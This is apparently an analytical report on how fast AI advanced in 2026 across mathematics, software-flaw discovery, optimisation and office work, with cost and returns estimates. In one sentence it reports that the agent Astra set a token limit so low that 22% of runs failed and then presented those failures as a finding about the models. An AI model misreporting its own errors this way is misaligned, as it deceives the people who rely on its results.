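Lists of open problems that mathematicians compiled before AI could solve any of them provide a baseline. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* counted solutions to problems on several of these lists.

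| List | Problems | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Smale's problems for the next century (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben Green's open problems (since 2018) | 101 | 13 from 2019 to 2025, then 2 and half of another in 2026 | 1 and a half |
| The Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The AI solution on Smale's list was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude Fable. On Green's list, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled Problem 44. An OpenAI model then answered half of Problem 100 by constructing a group that is not sofic.

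Before 2026, mathematicians solved just under two of Green's problems a year. The three advances in about eight months of 2026 are only weak evidence of an acceleration, because at the old rate three or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. One of the three also had no reported AI contribution.

The Erdős list is much longer, but its dates are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited on Bloom's website, although Bloom had warned against using the data this way. In this data, the rate of solutions rises in 2024, for reasons METR couldn't explain, and again in 2026, when AI solutions multiplied. METR concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the change was hard to measure. It found a much sharper acceleration in the discovery of software flaws, and no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms.

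### The results of autumn 2026

The evidence for acceleration became much stronger within weeks. In September OpenAI used a large swarm of AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI turned its model on these problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. An academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

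On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. Nearly all came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the problems and special cases for another 27%. 42% had a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

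One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where zeros could lie.

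On 20 November Alpöge proved the hypothesis itself and a generalised form, using an internal version of Claude. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the search towards particular approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

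Few people had expected a solution so soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The UCLA mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close. He had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, Anthropic's spending may have brought the solution forward by months rather than decades.

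Three more advances followed or ran alongside these, with different amounts of human work.

- On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with a notion of length and angle) maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. An unreleased model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). A formal version passed computer checks.
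- On the same day Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of statistical predictions about class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in a number system. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Computers checked the main theorems.
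- Between August and November, people using AI to search for elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation, raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The rank measures how rich a curve's supply of fractional solutions is. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the method to the mathematician Noam Elkies, who introduced it in 2006. The searches left open whether ranks have a limit.

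Only one Millennium problem was solved in the list's first 26 years, and then two more were solved in under three months. Both are also on Smale's list, which now has at least seven solved problems, up from five. The acceleration on these lists is now plain, though METR's doubts in August were reasonable.

This doesn't yet show that returns to spending have improved, because the number of problems solved can grow exponentially while the ECI rises steadily. If each 5-point gain doubled the number of open problems a model could solve, the recent pace of 14 points a year would increase that number about sevenfold each year.

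The actual count grew much faster, from almost no significant solutions before May to hundreds since September. Perhaps many open problems are similarly difficult, so models became able to solve them at about the same time. Companies also began to spend far more on open problems after the early successes attracted attention. Both probably contributed, but the dates of the solutions don't show how much each did.

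### What single results have cost

Developers and outside researchers have put prices on several of these results.

| Result | Date (2026) | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | July | About $100,000 | Model use over 60 hours |
| OpenAI's ten results | August | Under $2,000 each | Tokens used to find the solutions |
| Navier–Stokes | September | Reportedly millions of dollars | Compute for a swarm of agents |
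| Five Erdős problems, in Epoch AI's tests | September | $47 to $1,384 | One successful attempt |
| OpenAI's 372 groups of results | October | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 each | Compute for an average result |

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The attack cost at least fifty times as much as each of OpenAI's ten results from a few days later, but the costs come from different companies, models and kinds of problem.

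Even the $2,000 figure is uncertain. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed for "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. Willison read this as a price per problem, but it could be the total for all ten, or about $200 each. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although an early version of Astra did the work. Adamczewski and Bloom found that Astra costs about twice as much for the same tokens, so $2,000 of work at Sol's prices would cost about $4,000 at Astra's.

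OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute per result in the October release, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but not the price. Leech and colleagues converted this into 1 to 20 million tokens, and then into dollars. The average leaves out some of the most important work. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the zeta function result and the special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, didn't come from the standard three-hour procedure. Leech and colleagues assume the zeta result took far more compute.

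The cost of a solution also varies between attempts, even with the same model and problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74, about the colouring of infinite graphs, in all six attempts that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, at costs ranging from $47 to $271.

Most of these prices cover only computation. People prepared the manuscripts for OpenAI's ten results, and Alpöge spent six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. At the $150 an hour that METR used for skilled engineers, six 40-hour weeks would cost $36,000, more than the model's tokens cost for many smaller results. But list prices overstate what a developer pays to run its own models.

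### Counting the failures

Most of these prices leave out failed attempts, an omission Willison noticed in OpenAI's ten results. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared it to reporting the price of a winning lottery ticket but not the losing ones. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

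Leaving out failures can also change the apparent shape of returns. In this invented example, a developer spends $1,000 on each problem it tries. In the second year it tries ten times as many, and more of them are hard.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total spending | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Problems solved | 10 | 40 |
| Spending on the solved problems only | $10,000 | $40,000 |
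| Announced price of a solution | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Price including failures | $10,000 | $25,000 |

Returns were sublinear. Ten times the money bought four times the solutions, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.6, and each of the 30 additional solutions cost $30,000. Someone who saw only the successes would conclude that returns were linear, because four times the money would seem to have bought four times the solutions.

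Epoch AI's Erdős tests show the same problem with real data. The two successes in the official run cost $218 and $247. The other 66 attempts reached the $300 limit, so the whole run cost about $20,000. Each solution therefore cost about $10,000, more than 40 times the average cost of a successful attempt.

These tests also give a rough measure of what extra money buys. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when the tests began, so Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's spending at Sol's lower rates. This let attempts run longer, and the failed ones used $545 to $572 each. In the extra time, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Epoch AI didn't count this result towards the score. Adamczewski and Bloom also made many further attempts, some with larger budgets, and solved two more problems.

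| Attempts | Approximate total spending | Problems solved | Cost of each added solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, counted up to $300 | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| The same attempts, counted to the end | $37,000 | 3 | $17,000 |
| All attempts, including repeats | Over $220,000 | 5 | Over $90,000 |

Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, an exponent of about 0.4. With so few solutions, one more or one fewer would change the exponent substantially, and the later attempts didn't follow a fixed protocol. But an exponent below 1 fits the pattern of repeated attempts on problems of uneven difficulty. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried them and three others some of the time. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the rest without success. If all those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance is probably below 2%.

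A newer model did better than an older one given more attempts. By the end of October, people and AI had solved 12 problems on the list besides the five that Astra solved for Epoch AI, and OpenAI's October release probably accounts for most of them. OpenAI's model typically used a few hours of compute on each problem it solved. Spending on capability can therefore produce solutions that a larger run-time budget wouldn't, but OpenAI hasn't published what it cost to build the model.

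A few groups have disclosed how many problems they tried.

| System | Problems tried | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs (2025) | 67 | 23 improved on the best known result | 34% |
| A proof-search agent on formalised Erdős problems | 353 statements | 9 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős (2026) | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model (October 2026) | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them complete | 9%, or 6% for complete solutions |

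These rates can't be compared as measures of skill. In Quanta Magazine, the AlphaEvolve team described its improvements as small, and in most of the other 44 cases the system only matched the best known result. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's 9% is well below the 45% it had reported earlier for a different set of problems.

If OpenAI's failed attempts cost as much as its successful ones, the success rates imply that each of the 372 results cost about 11 times its announced compute, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, and each complete solution about 17 times, or $1,700 to $17,000. The true costs may be higher, because failed attempts tend to run longer. In Epoch AI's test, all of the failures ran to the limit. Even $17,000, though, is modest for an answer that specialists had wanted for years.

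### More papers

The number of papers is another possible measure of output. In January 2026, mathematicians submitted 377 combinatorics papers to arXiv, the site where they post work before publication. In July they submitted 743. METR gives a monthly average of 368 for 2025, so the doubling took place within about six months.

Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints on the site whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Many of the others may have used it for editing, programming or finding references. Some of the rise may also reflect changes in how often authors disclose AI use, and some who use it surely don't mention it.

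The two series cover different months and fields, so they can't show how much of the growth in combinatorics came from AI. The July total was about twice the 2025 average. If AI accounted for all the extra papers, it would have contributed to at least half of that month's submissions, which is double the share of authors across mathematics who acknowledged using it a month later. That is possible, since combinatorics has many short, easily stated problems that suit current models.

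The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, as METR also cautions. AI makes minor results easier to write up, so authors may publish results they would once have set aside. Referees also can't read twice as many papers in six months. Returns could therefore be high when measured in papers but much lower when measured in results that other mathematicians use.

### What mathematicians conclude from the results

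Mathematicians disagree mainly about how much of mathematics consists of solving stated problems. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto argued on an Epoch AI podcast in January 2026 that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, strong in some kinds of work and weak in others. In February, after the First Proof challenge, he wrote that AI was very likely "bigger than the computer", which is compatible with his earlier view. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Litt says that finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it, and no count of solved problems measures that skill.

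Tao told Quanta in April that models were good at searching long lists for easy problems, and that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he said that most evidence of AI's research ability did not come from controlled experiments. Epoch AI's Erdős test addresses several of these concerns, but most of the famous results still come from companies that chose which problems to attempt and which results to publish.

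Others give the results more weight. Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge said that AI had gone this year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* in October. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote the same month that a human who proved OpenAI's result on the zeta function would instantly win a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

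Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, made the most extreme forecast. In August he predicted that by the end of 2026 at least a million conjectures would be proved and about 99% of the questions then open would be answered. Published results are far short of that. In late November, Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

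It is also disputed whether the proofs contain new ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in November that the October result on the zeta function combined many things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used completely different ideas. If he is right, AI can do more than recombine known methods, but the proof's length makes his impression hard to check quickly.

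International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" about the solution, though he would have been happier if people had found it. Nobody, he pointed out, has yet grasped the whole argument. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that AI companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

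Once Lean accepted the Riemann proof, the work was complete for anyone who only wanted to know that the theorem is true. Much of the work of understanding the proof remains, and human attention limits how fast that work can go. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Mathematicians are trying to turn the 17 million lines of code into explanations that specialists can follow, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

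## Has mathematics advanced faster than other domains?

Between 2021 and November 2026, AI systems went from scoring below schoolchildren on word problems to helping a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. They also became much better at programming, finding security flaws and doing office work. Comparing these rates of progress requires the same kind of measure for each field, such as an index or a count of discoveries. By such measures, AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in paid office work or improving well-known algorithms, but not clearly faster than in software engineering or finding software flaws.

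### Indices for single domains

Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics (Math-ECI), software engineering (SWE-ECI) and cybersecurity (Cyber ECI). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Math-ECI and 164 on SWE-ECI, against 166 on the general ECI (Barry and Lee 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the general ECI (164) but higher on SWE-ECI (167). OpenAI had announced Astra as the best model for software engineering to date, so the ranking probably depends on which coding tests an analyst includes.

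A Math-ECI of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general score of 170. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values in the general index, then finds the capability that best predicts the model's mathematics scores. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. The index formula gives 80% for a capability of about 162, so that would be the model's domain score if it had taken only that test. With several tests, the domain score is the capability that best fits all the results together.

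This method can't show that one domain has advanced faster than another over the years. Suppose the general index rises 14 points in a year, while the best score on a mathematics test goes from 20% to 80% and the best score on a law test goes from 33% to 67%. The general fit will give the mathematics test a slope of about 0.2 and the law test about 0.1. Converting the scores back with those slopes yields a rise of 14 points in both domains, because the steeper slope cancels out the faster gain in mathematics. Epoch AI says that all its domain indices rise at the same overall pace as the general one, and warns against using them to compare long-term trends.

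They are still useful for spotting a sudden jump, or a company whose models are unusually strong in one domain. Barry (May 2026), in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, found that in most generations Anthropic's models had done better in software and worse in mathematics than their general scores predicted. The mathematics gap seemed to be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. These differences are small next to the growth of the whole index. At 14 points a year, the six points between Astra's two domain scores equal about five months of progress.

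They are also uncertain. A model needs only two benchmarks in a domain to get a domain score. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty partly by resampling each model's results, but two results can form only three different samples (the first twice, the second twice, or one of each). The general scores also change, even for the same model. Epoch AI reported that Astra's had risen from 166 to 169 by late October.

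Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method on 4 November, but only partly for the domain indices. It now takes the difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit but still estimates each model's domain capability with the older least-squares method. The September scores for Astra and Fable 5.1 predate the switch, so comparing them with December's scores mixes two methods. A gap of about a point between a model's Math-ECI and its general score could now also come from the difference in method.

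Models that are good in one domain tend to be good in the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks and reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A correlation of 1 means that both tests rank the models in the same order. Some of the agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, because a much newer model does better on almost any test.

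As Barry notes, the indices reflect how hard tasks are for AI systems, so none of them measures how close AI is to human experts. The order of difficulty can be almost reversed for people. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse. A Math-ECI of 170 and a SWE-ECI of 164 therefore don't imply that Astra is closer to a good mathematician than to a good programmer.

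### Discoveries

METR's August 2026 study of discovery rates covered software flaws and optimisation problems as well as mathematics. The table shows flaws that four software projects or companies disclosed. The yearly pace assumes disclosures continue at the same rate for the rest of 2026.

| Source | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
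| OpenSSL (encryption for internet traffic) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The acceleration is sharp in all four rows, but AI's role is clear only in the first two. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's disclosures credit AI. Undeclared AI use may account for many of the rest, or companies may simply have looked harder because they feared attackers with AI. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of their importance. METR found less acceleration among the more severe flaws, and VulnCheck, a security firm METR cites, reported that the number of flaws known to have been exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all disclosed flaws grew by 45%. That gap may narrow, because exploitation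 can come months or years after disclosure.

In optimisation, by contrast, METR collected the history of seven problems in which people try to improve a single number, and found no clear change of pace in any of them.

| Problem | Recent progress | Known contribution from AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun (training a small language model quickly) | Regular records since September 2025 | Five records, a fairly small share of the total gain |
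| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier quickly) | Two recent gains of ordinary size | Cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish (a chess program, on fixed hardware) | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One change, which made the program 0.6% faster |
| Matrix multiplication (the exponent for how the work grows with size) | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |
| Gurobi (a commercial optimisation program) | Yearly speedups of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% | None credited |
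| MIPLIB (a public library of optimisation problems) | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize (compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia) | No new record since October 2023 | None |

In August, METR placed mathematics between these two groups. Autumn results have since moved it much closer to software flaws, and perhaps past them. METR's series for flaws end in August, so they can't show whether security research accelerated again in the autumn.

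The two kinds of measure can differ widely. The Cyber ECI rose from 157 for GPT-5.4 in March to 171 for Astra, while the same models' general scores rose from about 156 to 169. The index therefore shows no unusual progress in security, even though OpenSSL's disclosures rose elevenfold.

### Paid and everyday work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web design. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported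 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and Astra.

Some of the rise came from better supporting software. The agents behind the 15.8% result could operate graphical programs and revise each draft after a second agent criticised it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. But all three models in that round had the improved software, so it can't explain why Fable 5 did about twice as well as the other two.

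The table compares the index with the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath and the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Its last column uses log-odds, which stretch out scores near 0% and 100%.

| Test | October 2025 | June 2026 | Latest score | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 19.5% | 87.8% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 0.47 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | 41.3% (November 2026) | 0.25 |
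| Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | | 74.2% (November 2026) | 0.17 |

Scores rose fastest in mathematics. This lead doesn't depend on the last, unreliable stretch near 100%, because up to June the monthly gain in log-odds was 0.42 on Tier 4 and 0.25 on the Remote Labor Index. But gains in log-odds aren't directly comparable across tests. The same improvement in a model produces a larger gain on a test whose questions are about equally hard than on one with a wide spread of difficulty. Epoch AI also corrected the answers to Tier 4, while any remaining errors in Humanity's Last Exam would hold its scores down.

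Mathematics took the lead only recently, at least on the tests below. According to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), in the first nine or ten months of 2025 the best score rose from 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, from 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, and from 75% to 85% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. These are gains of 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 in log-odds. Errors in the original FrontierMath lowered the mathematics figure, but probably not by enough to change the order.

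Fable 5's performance varies widely across domains. It solved 88% of Tier 4 and matched professionals on 16% of freelance projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it fully solved 3% of the tasks on a benchmark of office work, the best result of any model tested.

The scoring rules explain part of this gap. A FrontierMath problem has one answer, while a report or a spreadsheet may have to meet many requirements. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it meets all of them only 36% of the time.

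Epoch AI found the same pattern in its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his work to AI agents, and they failed at every task. By October the institute had a set of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would have, a Google account and one attempt. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but that every piece of work would still have had to be revised or rejected. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November and again found that none met the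 standard for employees.

This test understates progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks once a model masters them keeps the average score low, no matter how many tasks models learn to do.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite end of the range, with 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models that can solve research-level mathematics therefore still sometimes misread pictures that most people understand at a glance.

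### Explanations for the uneven progress

The most popular explanation is ease of checking, which helps developers train models and lets users keep only the attempts that work. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that reasoning models had improved most in domains where answers are easy to verify. Progress in games fits this explanation too. According to Epoch AI, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game with a clear win condition, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

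But results are just as easy to check in the problems where METR found no acceleration. A stopwatch can time a speedrun, and a fixed series of games can rate a chess program. People have to judge every one of the freelance projects, yet the best score on them rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Easy checking helps, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for fast progress. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with an automatic checker for only one of them. No company has published such a comparison by domain. In the closest experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four research tasks and saw a model's efficiency fall by about half, but that concerned run time, not training.

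Another possible explanation is that models improve fastest in the domains their companies work on hardest. If so, companies with different priorities should have models with different strengths, as Barry found. Anthropic's models have been relatively strong in software for years and Astra is relatively strong in mathematics, though their general scores are close. But these differences amount to a few index points, or a few months of progress, so training effort alone seems unlikely to explain the wide gap between research mathematics and office work. To test this, researchers would need to know how much each company spent on each domain and when that spending changed.

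METR's first possible explanation is run-time spending, since people may have paid for far more searching in some domains than in others. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million of credits for its Mythos Preview model to find and fix software flaws, and METR notes that other developers have similar programmes. If spending explained the surge, the same model would have found about as many flaws per dollar as before while the total rose. Nobody seems to have published the number of flaws found per dollar with spending on failed searches included.

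It isn't clear that more spending would improve results on the optimisation problems. METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun budgeted about $10,000 for each run, and the gains were 1.5% at most. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who predicted "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead" because all the tokens spent on that contest had produced so little.

In professional work, some recent gains came with lower spending per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Those are OpenAI's own figures, but if they are right, higher run-time spending can't explain the higher score.

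The structure of the problems probably explains more of the contrast among discoveries. Old software contains thousands of separate flaws, and mathematics has thousands of open questions, many of which few people have attempted. A speed record is a single target that experts have already spent years trying to beat.

Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, and that an expert would need 1–10 hours to find each flaw in one third of them, 10–100 hours in another third, and 100–1,000 hours in the rest. A model that improves from one-hour to ten-hour tasks goes from finding almost none of these flaws to finding about 333. If the next improvement to a speed record takes 500 hours, the same model adds nothing to the record, even though its skill has grown by the same amount.

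METR's data partly support this. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. This suggests that AI is finding the less severe flaws first, though severity is only a loose proxy for difficulty. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. METR finds it puzzling that such methods haven't sped up the public record. The speedup is probably missing because METR chose series with long, dense histories, where people have already found the easy improvements.

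If this explanation is right, monthly discoveries in a fixed body of software should fall as the easy flaws run out, even with the same model and budget. Explanations based on spending or training effort don't predict that decline. A few months of data can't test the prediction, particularly when better models keep arriving.

Finally, companies may hide some of their progress. They gain publicity from a famous proof and must normally disclose a flaw for users to fix it, but a faster way to train models is a commercial secret. Companies have announced some of these improvements. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve made one operation in its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%, and OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped raise the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. Anthropic also limits how much its public models will help with developing frontier language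 models, which could hold back outsiders who work on related problems.

Internal records would settle the matter, and METR saw some of Anthropic's in the autumn. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old pace, while including unreleased models puts recent progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. That estimate concerns general capability, not optimisation alone. Secrecy also can't explain the whole table of optimisation problems, because the series for chess programs and the matrix multiplication exponent are flat too, and nobody has much commercial reason to hide a better program or a smaller exponent.

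### Relative speed and relative returns

These comparisons measure the speed of progress. Comparing returns also requires the growth of spending in each domain, which no company publishes, and a modest shift in budgets could explain mathematics' lead without any difference in returns. In log-odds, Tier 4 scores rose about 1.8 times as fast as Remote Labor Index scores. Suppose spending on office skills tripled over the year, or doubled about 1.6 times, as OpenAI's total compute spending has been doing. If each doubling produced the same gain in both domains, spending on mathematics would have needed to double about 2.9 times, a 7.5-fold rise. Its share of the budget would then have grown about two and a half times, say from 2% to 5%. A shift of that size is plausible, given how hard the leading companies competed over famous problems in 2026.

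Run-time compute is the exception, because outsiders can measure what each attempt uses. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets raised scores much more on FrontierMath than on software engineering or medical conversations. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Extra run-time spending therefore seems to improve results more in mathematics than in most other domains, though the FrontierMath result is based on few problems.

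Some of the missing figures on training exist. METR saw data on training compute in individual areas during its review of Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The areas may be stages of training, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, rather than subjects, in which case even the unredacted figures might not show what Anthropic spends on mathematics.

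## What are the returns to research effort?

AI developers spend much of their research budgets looking for better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Economists have measured the returns to this kind of spending in other industries for decades and have usually found that they fall.

### The Jones model

The usual starting point is a 1995 model by the economist Charles I. Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

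improvement per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is research labour and A is the current level of technology. λ sets how much a larger workforce increases the rate of discovery, and β sets how past progress affects new progress. If β is zero, a fixed workforce improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, each further percent of improvement takes more work, so progress slows unless the workforce grows. If β is negative, progress speeds up even with a fixed workforce.

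Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^λ × A^(−β). For this rate to stay constant, growth in labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L must equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L = λ ÷ β

This ratio is the return to research. At a return of 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles the level of technology. At 0.5, doubling the level of technology takes four times the effort.

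In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published measurements for industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. They found β to be clearly positive, so steady progress required ever more research effort. Each researcher's productivity was falling, which the rate of progress alone would not show.

In a hypothetical case where λ and β both equal 1, effort and technology each triple every year until year 0, when effort stops growing.

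| Year | Technology if effort keeps tripling | Technology if effort stays at its year 0 level | Growth over the year with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 300 | 210 | 2.1 times |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 430 | 1.3 times |

With fixed effort, progress continues, but it adds the same amount each year instead of multiplying.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

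For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency as the level of technology, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. Algorithmic progress cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Estimates of the general rate vary widely. In 2024, a study led by Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated a threefold yearly gain in pre-training. Whitfill's group later estimated 3.5-fold for the whole development process, and in 2026 Ho estimated tenfold. Gundlach's group found slower progress in pre-training, especially at small scale. Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate about sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold.

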